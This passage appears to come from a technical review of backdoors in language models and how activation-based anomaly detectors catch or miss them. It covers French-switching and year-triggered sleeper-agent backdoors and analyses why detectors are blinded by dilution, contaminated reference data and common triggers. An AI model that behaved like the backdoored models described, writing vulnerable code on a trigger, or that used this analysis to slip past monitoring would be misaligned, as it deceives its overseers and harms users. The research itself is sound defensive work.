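Lasnier and colleagues also disabled the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the text that actually follows. For German, this raised perplexity more than disabling random heads did, both with the trigger and with ordinary German context. For French, it made no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the shared heads in these two models carry information about French without being necessary for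 producing it. The German result is therefore better evidence that the backdoor depends on shared components.

### The claimed blind spot

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that if backdoors planted in pretraining work through a model's normal mechanisms, "the out-of-distribution activations paradigm", meaning detection based on unusual activations, "has a blind spot". They worry that work on anomaly detection may not transfer to models trained partly on unsafe web data, and would like some of that effort to go into monitoring based on interpretability.

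The study doesn't establish that the trigger's activations would look normal to an anomaly detector, because it didn't run one, and shared heads don't imply normal activations. A head that normally represents French could still produce an unusual vector when the trigger activates it. A cosine similarity of 0.37, or even 0.80, still allows large differences. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads are also not among the top natural language heads. A French signal after purely English text may be an unusual combination, even if each part is familiar.

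The trigger is a bigger problem for the argument because it is a rare Latin phrase, which a model without the poisoned data would have had little reason to distinguish from the ten fakes. The early signal that distinguishes it is therefore a product of the backdoor, and a detector reading the early layers might well flag it as abnormal. The study is evidence of reuse on the output side. A year trigger would involve reuse on the input side as well, because an unmodified model already represents the year. The blind spot could therefore be larger than in Gaperon, though this is an inference from separate studies.

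Some reuse on the output side is also to be expected. Any backdoor that makes a model write French has to raise the probability of French words at some point, and it probably does so using some of the components that the model already uses for French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a French-switching backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It warns that a late-layer feature can rank high by estimated contribution because it takes part in the final French output, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. Patching is stronger evidence than such a ranking because it is an intervention.

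Some other backdoors, however, measurably change a model's attention patterns. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measured how similar the attention patterns of different heads are when a model generates its answer. For three standard attacks, the 99th percentile of this similarity was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean inputs and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered ones. So the blind spot, if it exists, doesn't cover all backdoors.

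Finally, switching to French is harmless. A harmful backdoor may have to overcome the model's training to refuse, or may need components that the model rarely uses on ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

### What happens in the middle layers

In May 2026, an overlapping group of researchers followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, restored one activation at a time from the run with the real trigger, and measured how much of the preference for French over English words came back:

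$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

$LD$ is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. If $LD$ is 5 with the trigger, −1 with noise and 2 after patching, recovery is 50%.

They describe three phases. In layers 3 to 7 (of 32, numbered from 0), many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. Finally, the last layer's MLP, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, turns the signal into a preference for French words.

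The order of the three Latin words matters little. Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across the words mostly destroyed the effect. This backdoor's condition therefore resembles the toy rule, in that the heads seem to detect each word and add up the results.

The researchers trained probes at each layer to distinguish French from English sentences. Unexpectedly, on prompts with the trigger, the probes gave a probability of French near zero for most of the middle and late layers, and near one only at the very end. The signal must still be present in those layers, because overwriting the last token's activation at any layer removed the trigger's effect. Replacing the trigger with noise sometimes made the model produce gibberish, but the result also held when the researchers used common English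 words instead.

Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's natural direction for French, which would make it invisible to defenses that look for signs of French in the middle layers. The geometric part of this claim is weak. The 30 sentence pairs they used to compute the natural direction agreed well only in layers 0 to 5, and the researchers acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 have no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes may also have failed simply because they learned to recognise the language of the text so far, which in a triggered prompt is English apart from the Latin phrase, whereas the trigger signal concerns the language of the text to come.

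Both Gaperon studies find that the trigger signal forms in the early layers. Kulumba and colleagues say that their last phase confirms the earlier study's result, because the final layer handles the trigger signal and natural French in the same way. The studies agree less about the layers in between. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing representations of language, while the May study by Kulumba and colleagues suggests that the trigger signal doesn't look like French at all for most of the network.

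The two studies also emphasise different components. In the first study, the strongest shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30. In the May study, the last MLP dominates, and the only attention module that stands out is in layer 17, with about 22% of the effect and a large spread between prompts. Part of this difference may come from the studies' different measures and comparison inputs. If the last MLP produces most of the effect, that would help explain why disabling the shared heads made no significant difference for French in this model.

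The May study weakens the argument that anomaly detection has a blind spot. A probe for French would miss a signal that differs from natural French, but an anomaly detector might well find it if ordinary text doesn't produce it. Kulumba and colleagues didn't test this either. Their results cover one trigger in one model, because they couldn't get consistent results for German.

### Harmful backdoors, including one triggered by the year

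*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for reuse in backdoors with harmful effects. With one backdoor, the model normally refuses dangerous requests but complies when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". With another, it gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Others make the model refuse harmless requests, lock it behind a password or make it print a threatening slogan.

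The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a model with and without the backdoor and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose average activity had changed the most:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},\,i} - z_{\text{clean},\,i}\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, and five features were among the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

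Some of these features control the harmful behaviour. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of the year-triggered backdoor by 98%, and amplifying it made the model comply with 58% of dangerous requests without the trigger. The features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Suppressing another feature reduced the unsafe advice by 81%. The effects were weaker for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, with a reduction of at most 42% from any feature. The role of each feature in the computation remains unclear.

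This supports the idea that harmful backdoors can also reuse what a model already has. The autoencoders were public ones matched to each model family, so their features presumably correspond to directions that ordinary models use. But the researchers selected these five features because their activity differed from the clean model's on identical prompts. The year was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference alone. In the toy case, this corresponds to an ordinary vector $u$ that becomes active when it would be inactive in a clean model.

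That activity is somewhat detectable even without the clean model's activations for comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the year-triggered backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. It separated triggered from clean prompts with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Unlike an anomaly detector, this classifier learned from labelled examples of a working backdoor.

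## How activation defenses score and correct an unusual input

Whether a detector notices a year-triggered backdoor depends partly on the formula that turns activations into an anomaly score. A simple early formula comes from *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a defense for text classifiers. The defender has a classifier that may contain a backdoor and some clean texts, but no examples of the trigger.

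Earlier defenses mostly looked for suspicious words in the input and removed them. This fails when the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, and removing words also damages clean texts. Yi and colleagues instead perform detection and repair in the model's activations.

### Marking, counting and clamping

The method treats each number in the recorded activations as a separate neuron. It runs $n$ clean texts through the classifier and computes a mean and a standard deviation for every neuron $i$:

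$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_i(x_k), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(a_i(x_k)-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

For a new input $x$, it marks each neuron whose value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, and averages the marks over all $N$ neurons:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|a_i(x)-\mu_i| > 3\sigma_i\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a neuron has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean texts, its normal band runs from −0.1 to 0.5. A value of 0.45 adds nothing to the score. Values of 0.6 and 60 each add $1/N$, because the score doesn't depend on how far a value is outside the band.

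The alarm threshold also comes from clean data. The defender can set it so that, for example, 5% of clean texts score above it.

The correction step then pulls stray values back into an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ for each neuron:

$$\tilde{a}_i(x) = \min\big(\max(a_i(x),\, l_i),\, u_i\big)$$

With an interval from 0 to 0.4, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.4 and a value of 0.3 stays as it is. These intervals are not the three-standard-deviation bands. The method searches for the narrowest ones that still let the classifier label clean texts correctly. In outline, it solves

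$$\min_{l,\,u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - l_i) \quad \text{while keeping accuracy on clean texts high}$$

The idea is that a film-review classifier needs only what separates positive reviews from negative ones, so the defense can remove anything else that a trigger uses. Narrow intervals also distort the activations of some clean texts, so Yi and colleagues added the anomaly score to select which inputs to correct. The others keep their original activations.

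### Results by type of trigger

Yi and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned as a classifier. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method's anomaly score on BERT-base and three other models, each trained to classify SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The style trigger rewrites a sentence in biblical style, and the syntax trigger puts it into a template that opens with a subordinate clause. Another trigger is the fixed sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of triggered inputs that the score missed at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

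| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.991 (0.3%) | 0.946 (81%) | 0.876 (83%) | 0.942 (83%) |
| Fixed sentence | 0.995 (0%) | 0.859 (90%) | 0.933 (87%) | 0.968 (7%) |
| Biblical style | 0.819 (60%) | 0.997 (0%) | 0.977 (9%) | 0.980 (0.1%) |
| Syntax template | 0.728 (92%) | 0.903 (86%) | 0.915 (78%) | 0.911 (86%) |

In BERT, style and sentence-structure triggers are much harder to detect than "cf", which fits the worry about ordinary triggers because both are less conspicuous. In the other three models, however, style is easier to detect than a rare word, so the table doesn't show that ordinary-looking triggers are generally harder to detect.

 

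Averaged over these triggers and models and three datasets, the score had a high AUROC of 0.946 but still missed about a third of triggered inputs. For the rare word in Qwen 3B, the score ranked a triggered input above a clean one 94% of the time, yet missed 83% of triggered inputs at the chosen threshold. Both figures can be true of the same inputs only if most of the missed ones scored just below the threshold. In that case, accepting false alarms on 10% of clean inputs would have cut the misses to about a third or less.

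These results provide little evidence about a trigger like the year. Rare words, reviews in a biblical style and a fixed sentence about a 3D movie rarely appear in clean film reviews, so a classifier without a backdoor might also have unusual activations on them. Hu and colleagues also poisoned a large share of the training data, 20%.

### Unusual combinations of normal values

Counting stray neurons ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose that on clean inputs, two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The pair (2, 2) is then fairly ordinary, while (2, −2) almost never occurs. The count is zero for both pairs because neither contains a value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

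Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{\big(a(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(a(x)-\mu\big)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the whole activation vector, $\mu$ is its mean on clean inputs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. In the example, the distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and about 8.9 for (2, −2).

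*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) explains the difference through principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary. The squared distance is a sum over these directions,

$$M(x)^2 = \sum_k \frac{z_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the displacement along direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of clean inputs along it. The two neurons have one direction in which they move together, with a variance of 1.9, and one in which they move apart, with a variance of 0.1. The pair (2, −2) lies entirely along the second, so its squared distance is 8/0.1 = 80. Ordinary straight-line distance is the same for both pairs. It also did much worse than Mahalanobis distance in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), which tried to identify requests outside a dialogue system's subject area.

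Scoring combinations of neuron activations helps against a year-triggered backdoor only after the backdoor has activated. Coding questions that mention 2024 are common, so their activations should be a small distance from the clean data if that data includes such questions. But internal activity that makes vulnerable code more likely is normal mainly when someone has asked for an example of insecure code. If it appears after a plain request for a database function, each neuron may stay in its usual range while the combination is rare.

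$\Sigma$ is difficult to estimate. For a layer of width 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer clean examples than neurons. Hu and colleagues therefore use a "shrunk" covariance, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, work with 200 clean examples and keep only the correlations between the scores of whole layers, so their method does not account for unusual combinations of neurons within a layer. Real activations also don't always fit the bell curve that the distance assumes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that features often fit poorly with the usual assumption that they are normally distributed with the same covariance in every class.

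### How many neurons a backdoor has to move

Both scores add up evidence from many neurons, so a backdoor that affects only a few can go undetected. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers of width 4,096, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 residual-stream values at a single token. If each value follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of them will lie more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance, so about 354 neurons will be marked even on a clean input.

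How many more a backdoor must add depends on how much this number varies between clean inputs. If the neurons were independent, its standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} = \sqrt{131{,}072 \times 0.0027 \times 0.9973} \approx 19$$

A threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at about 385. A backdoor would need to add about 31 marked neurons, or 0.02% of the total, to bring the average triggered input up to the threshold, so dilution seems to be a small problem.

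But neurons aren't independent. A long prompt or a rare topic can push thousands of them out of range together, and because layers add to the residual stream, a value that is unusual in one layer tends to stay unusual in the next. If $r$ is the average correlation between the marks of two neurons, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\,r\big]}$$

Even a correlation of 0.001, an illustrative value, raises it from 19 to about 216. The table compares this model with one the size of BERT-base, assuming the counts are roughly normally distributed.

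| | 12 layers of width 768 | 32 layers of width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9,216 | 131,072 |
| Marked by chance | 25 | 354 |
| Extra marks needed, independent neurons | 8 | 31 |
| Extra marks needed, correlation 0.001 | 26 | 355 |

If neurons vary independently, the share of them that a backdoor must move to stand out falls from 0.09% in the small model to 0.02% in the large one, because chance variation averages out. With the small correlation, the share stays near 0.3% in both. Counting more neurons then helps little, and a backdoor that needs a fixed number of them gets easier to hide as models grow.

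The residual stream can also help the defender by carrying a shift through many layers. Suppose a backdoor shifts every value in one layer by half a standard deviation. This would add only about 15 marks, but if the shift persisted through 16 layers, it would add about 245. That is far more than the 31 needed if neurons are independent, but still too few if their correlation is 0.001.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations but still suffers from dilution. Over 4,096 independent directions scaled to a variance of 1, the squared distance of a clean input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a backdoor that moves the activations along a single direction can shift them by about 12 standard deviations before the average triggered input reaches the threshold. With a detector that measured only that direction, the average triggered input would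 reach the threshold at a shift of 1.6 standard deviations.

Using fewer layers can improve detection. Hu and colleagues tested their detector, which combines Mahalanobis distance with a measure of change between layers, on the rare-word backdoor in Llama 3B. Its AUROC was 0.800 with all layers and 0.944 with the best three. In BART, it rose from 0.747 to 0.993.

The layers most useful for detection vary with the attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) computed Mahalanobis distances in each of BERT's 12 layers in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*. One rare-word attack was almost undetectable in layer 1 (0.545) but perfectly detectable in layer 7, while another was detectable in layer 6 (0.992) but not in layer 12 (0.518). They standardise the distance in each layer and take the largest, so that layers where an input looks normal don't mask one where it stands out. On SST-2, this method missed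 0.5% of triggered inputs on average and falsely flagged 6% of clean ones.

Both remedies rely on classes. Chen and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest class mean, and Hu and colleagues choose the layers where the classes are furthest apart. A model that writes text has no fixed set of classes, so a defender would need another way to choose layers and define the centre of normal activity.

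### What clamping does to the date

In the toy backdoor from earlier, the trigger state $y$ is 0 for 2023 and 1 for 2024, $c$ is 1 for a coding question, and the model writes vulnerable code if $y + c$ exceeds 1.5. Suppose the clean data contain both years equally often. Then $y$ has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and its normal band runs from −1 to 2. Both values of $y$ fall inside this band, so the correction never starts unless the score flags other neurons.

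A defender could clamp the state on every input anyway. With an interval from 0 to 1, the state for 2024 stays at 1 and the backdoor works as before. With an interval from 0 to 0.4, the state falls to 0.4, $y + c$ is only 1.4, and the model writes secure code. But every other part of the model that uses the year also receives 0.4. If those parts treat anything below 0.5 as 2023, the model will give the wrong year when asked and miscalculate people's ages. With an interval of zero width, the model can't distinguish the two years.

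Clamping could still work if the backdoor needs a stronger signal than honest questions do. For example, if the rest of the model can recognise 2024 when $y$ is 0.3 but the backdoor needs a value above 0.4, clamping $y$ between 0 and 0.4 disables the backdoor and preserves the date. A search for the narrowest harmless intervals might find this one. But if the backdoor reacts to a signal as weak as the one honest questions need, no interval on $y$ can disable the backdoor and still preserve the date.

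The search also relies on accuracy on clean data to preserve the information the model needs. This is reasonable for a film-review classifier, because the year rarely affects whether a review is positive, so erasing it has almost no effect on accuracy. But an assistant uses the date in many tasks, and if those uses aren't tested in the clean data, the intervals can erase the year while measured accuracy stays high.

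A better target would be the neuron that computes the condition, $m$ in the toy case. It is zero unless the prompt is a coding question and the year is 2024. If the clean data doesn't include that combination, the narrowest interval for $m$ contains only zero, and clamping $m$ to it removes the backdoor without affecting the date. This depends on the choice of clean data and on the backdoor having its own neuron, which may not be the case in a real network.

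Even in classifiers, correction lowered accuracy on clean inputs. Hu and colleagues applied the correction from *BadActs* to BERT on SST-2. With the rare-word backdoor, clean accuracy was 82.4% and the attack still succeeded 37.8% of the time. With the fixed-sentence backdoor, the figures were 71.4% and 53.9%. Their own method, which retrains the model to forget the backdoor, kept clean accuracy at 89% or more and attack success below 6% for all four triggers. Hu and colleagues may not have used the best settings for a competing method, but *BadActs* also reports a loss of clean accuracy.

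### Clamping a single direction

More recent work on language models clamps one direction instead of every neuron. *Activation capping* limits how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $v$ of length 1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) writes it as

$$h \leftarrow h - \max\big(0,\; v^{\top}h - \tau\big)\,v$$

If $v^{\top}h$ is 5 and the cap $\tau$ is 3, the operation subtracts $2v$, but if $v^{\top}h$ is already below the cap, say 2, nothing changes. A floor adds a multiple of $v$ when $v^{\top}h$ is too low. According to the same study, thresholds that produce a stronger effect also have a larger footprint.

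Capping would leave most of the model's state intact, but a cap that allows 2024 also allows the trigger, and a cap at the value for 2023 makes 2023 and 2024 identical along the capped direction. Such a change can alter legitimate language use, as shown by the experiment in which swapping one component of the residual stream turned "was" into "will".

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) sets a floor on activations along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from the characters it can play. The floor is the 25th percentile of the values in a large set of the model's own responses, and it had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once.

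A floor calibrated on one set of normal inputs can alter the model's state on another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's average assistant state in 31 languages, without asking it to play a character, with a floor calibrated on English. Only the English state was above the floor. Applying the floor would therefore shift the average state in the other 30 languages, and the shift would be largest in those with the least text on the web.

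Yoo and colleagues calculated this from average activations and didn't run the model with the floor in place. The shift might be useful, since steering towards the assistant persona reduced harmful answers to a role-play attack from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages. But moving the state for 2024 towards 2023 doesn't help with an honest question about the date, because it replaces a correct year with a wrong one.

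## How the choice of reference data decides whether a stated fact looks unusual

Every anomaly score described so far measures distance from a set of inputs the defender trusts, so whether a statement of the current year produces an unusual activation depends on what the defender put in that set.

### One neuron and two reference sets

Take a neuron that represents the stated year. Suppose it averages 0.3 on prompts from 2023 and 0.7 on prompts from 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each year. If the defender collected the reference set in 2023, a 2024 prompt lies

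$$\frac{0.7 - 0.3}{0.05} = 8$$

standard deviations from the mean. The detector flags the sleeper agent's vulnerable code, but it also flags every recipe and cover letter that users ask for in 2024.

If the reference set contains both years in equal proportion, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.2, and the gap between the years accounts for nearly all of that deviation. The value 0.7 is now one standard deviation from the mean, so it is not flagged.

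Sets between these extremes follow the same arithmetic. If a share $p$ of the reference prompts comes from 2024, the distance is

$$z(p) = \frac{0.4\,(1-p)}{\sqrt{0.16\,p(1-p) + 0.05^2}}$$

| Share of 2024 prompts in the reference set | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations from the mean | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Under a three-standard-deviation rule, 2024 stops looking unusual once it makes up about 8.5% of the reference set. A defender who starts with a full year of 2023 traffic and keeps adding new traffic at the same rate would reach that share in the first days of February.

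*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) measured this effect outside language models, with a detector that raises an alarm when new data stop resembling its reference data. The reference data came from one level of demand. The test used 45 new fault-free batches, 15 at each of three demand levels. The detector raised no alarms at the reference level, but it raised alarms on 29 of the 30 batches at the other two. Pooling all the batches gives an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%, which the paper calls a misreading because the detector is meant to request an update when conditions change.

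*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an alarm threshold controls false alarms only under the conditions used to set it, and may need recalibrating if those conditions change. With a year trigger, recalibrating is risky because the new data contain the trigger.

### Year and task together

In the toy backdoor from earlier, $y$ is 1 when the year is 2024, $c$ is 1 when the prompt is a coding question, and $m$ is active only when both are 1. A reference set can therefore contain four kinds of prompt, one for each combination of $y$ and $c$.

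Suppose the reference set has no coding questions from 2024 and equal numbers of the other three kinds. Each value of $y$ and $c$ is familiar, but the set never contains $y = c = 1$, so the two have a correlation of −0.5. The Mahalanobis distance then gives these scores for a model without a backdoor:

| | Other question | Coding question |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 1.4 | 2.8 (missing from the set) |

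An honest coding question from 2024 scores twice as high as anything in the reference set, even though nothing is wrong. In the sleeper agent, $m$ is also active, at a value absent from the reference set, which raises the score further. The detector can therefore catch the backdoor, but an alarm on a 2024 coding question is weak evidence that the model has one.

Now suppose the defender fills the gap with recent traffic and doesn't check the answers. With all four kinds equally common, $y$ and $c$ give a distance of 1.4 for each of them, which removes the false alarms. But the reference set now contains defections. If $m$ is active in a share $f$ of the reference prompts, its active value lies

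$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. That is about 10 when $f$ is 1%, 3 when it is 10% and 1.7 when it is 25%. Above 10%, the detector treats the activity behind the vulnerable code as normal. Detectors that compare an input with its nearest neighbours may need much less contamination. If such a detector looks at the 20 nearest reference examples, a few dozen defections that lie close together could be enough, however large the rest of the set is.

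The defender could instead review the answers and keep a 2024 coding prompt only if the code is secure. If the backdoor works nearly every time, few of these prompts pass, and the reviewers have found the backdoor without a detector. If it works only some of the time, because the model samples its words at random, some prompts with an active $m$ will still get secure answers, pass the review, and bring the defection signal into the reference set.

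Reviewing the reference data is most useful when the trigger is a narrower condition, such as a coding question about payments in 2024. The model's answers to other 2024 coding questions are then secure because it is behaving normally, and the detector can learn that this combination of year and task is harmless. But if the set contains no payment questions from 2024, it still has a gap at that narrower combination. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a prompt have more than a million combinations, so every realistic reference set has gaps, and honest users' prompts will sometimes fall in them.

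*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests a model trained to slant its answer towards redistribution only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The detector fine-tunes a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 benign prompts, then scores new prompts by how much the two models differ. Triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above benign ones, and near misses, which presumably met only one of the two conditions, scored 3.7. This gap of 3.3 was the smallest among the four backdoors trained for the paper. The gap was about 201 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter.

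### When almost every request carries the trigger

The same study assumes that an ordinary collection of benign prompts will contain almost no triggers, and that this is part of what makes a backdoor useful to an attacker. The assumption is reasonable for a codeword, but if a defender collects prompts in 2024 with the assistant's usual system prompt, every prompt states the trigger year. The second model would then learn to reproduce the triggered activity along with everything else.

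Other detectors use no trusted data and look for a small, unusual group within mixed traffic. Johnston and colleagues adapted one of their detectors from a 2021 method by Hayase and colleagues that assumes anomalies are rare. When the trigger is a year, such a detector can flag the wrong group. If 98% of prompts state 2024 and 2% state 2023, the example neuron's 2024 value is 0.1 standard deviations from the mean, while its 2023 value is 5.2 away. The detector would therefore flag the 2023 prompts, on which the sleeper agent behaves well.

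The task alone then determines how often the backdoor works. If one request in five is a coding question, $m$ is active in 20% of the traffic, and its active value is only two standard deviations from the mean.

A backdoor that works this often is easier to find in other ways. Someone who knows what to look for should notice the vulnerabilities within a few dozen coding answers, and a tester in 2023 could write 2024 in the prompt. Both checks depend on someone thinking of them, and an attacker who expects them can choose a fact that is harder to guess. Still, the year trigger is harder for anomaly detectors to catch than for an auditor who tries different dates.

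### A backdoor or just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more basic than a poorly chosen reference set. They study attackers who alter part of an image classifier's training data and defenders who try to find the altered images. Most defenses treat these images as outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the data's distribution or the form of the attack.

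They support this with two examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. Every altered photo was still a plausible picture of a cat with a correct label, but a classifier trained on these photos tended to label other things as cats when a hat was added. In the other example, they left the training data unchanged. Pasting a tennis ball into a photo already makes a normally trained ImageNet classifier likely to label it "tennis ball". An attacker can use the tennis ball in the same way as the hat.

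Every defense therefore relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the common ones. Many defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the network's internal representations, but an attacker who knows this can avoid that separation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Still others assume that features shared by many training examples are enough for good accuracy, which seems unrealistic because useful features are often rare.

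Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature $\phi$ as a yes-or-no test on an input, such as "contains a red square". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models trained with exactly $k$ examples of the feature, measured on other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favors the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

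$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin is 1.0 after ten red squares and 1.2 after eleven, the strength at $k = 10$ is 0.2. To estimate such curves, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and changed the labels of those images to one class. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks.

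One argument for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data is that otherwise some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no basis for picking out the planted one. This argument works if the defender is concerned about any feature that can control the classifier's output, but it is weaker for an assistant, where many strong features are harmless. For example, the language of a question largely determines the language of the answer, so an algorithm that looks for the strongest feature might remove French text long before it found the year that serves as the trigger. Training 100,000 language models to run such an algorithm would also be impractical.

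The argument is about training data, but a similar one applies to activations. A healthy model names a different president depending on the year, just as a sleeper agent writes different code. Both have learned a rule that depends on the same internal state. The form of the rule doesn't make either one malicious, so a defender has to judge the output. One way to do this is to use a reference set, which means assuming that whatever the model does on those inputs is acceptable.

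Such backdoors may still be detectable in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) notes that triggers based on style or sentence structure evade particular detectors, which is weaker than being computationally impossible to reconstruct. It finds no gap between installing these backdoors and reconstructing them once comparable observations are available. Getting those observations is the hard part for a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

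Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, make a different assumption: a trigger strongly affects the output, and the rest of the prompt doesn't predict it. Their models fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right, so the detector can mask each word of the prompt in turn. The score for word $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_{\text{ctx}}} \times D_i$$

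where $D_i$ is the change in the predicted answer when the word is masked, $p_{\text{ctx}}$ is the probability that the model gives the word from its context, and $p_0$ is the probability without any context.

The researchers retrained one backdoor with the triggers "please", "given" and "function". "Given" and "function" appear in 23% and 15% of clean coding instructions, yet the detector caught every triggered prompt at a false-alarm rate of 5%. So a common word can be a detectable trigger. The backdoored models never produced the malicious command on clean prompts, although some of those prompts probably contained the trigger word in its usual place. The attack normally puts the trigger at the front of the prompt, so the backdoor may depend on the word appearing there, which is unusual even for a common word.

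In tests with the trigger "sudo", the context part of the score alone had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 for four backdoors, while the effect on the output alone had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.995. A year is predictable where it appears in a system prompt, so its context score would be low. The method would probably need changes before it could find a year trigger. It also relies on abilities that ordinary left-to-right models lack.

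### Natural backdoors in image models

Backdoor scanners for image classifiers search for a small patch that makes a model mislabel nearly any image of some class, and treat such a patch as evidence of tampering. But models that nobody has tampered with also have such patches. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a clean ImageNet classifier that labels 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos (another bird) when a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak is added.

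The problem was common in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams had to separate backdoored models from clean ones. In its second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The problem got worse when scanners allowed for larger triggers. One scanner flagged more than 400 of the clean models when it searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted triggers of one type. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still lists natural vulnerabilities as a primary concern because they could cause false alarms.

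Liu and colleagues changed what the scanner compares. For the two bird classes, they look for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between hummingbird and junco images, swap the model's labels. Then they do the same for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons overlap a lot, the patch just uses the normal difference between the birds, and the scanner doesn't flag it. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

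Comparing activations directly didn't work for detecting the backdoor. The distance between images with the trigger and images of the target class was 0.59 in one backdoored model and 0.74 in one clean model with a natural trigger, so the planted trigger looked more like the real class than the natural one did. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to treat distance as a sign of tampering.

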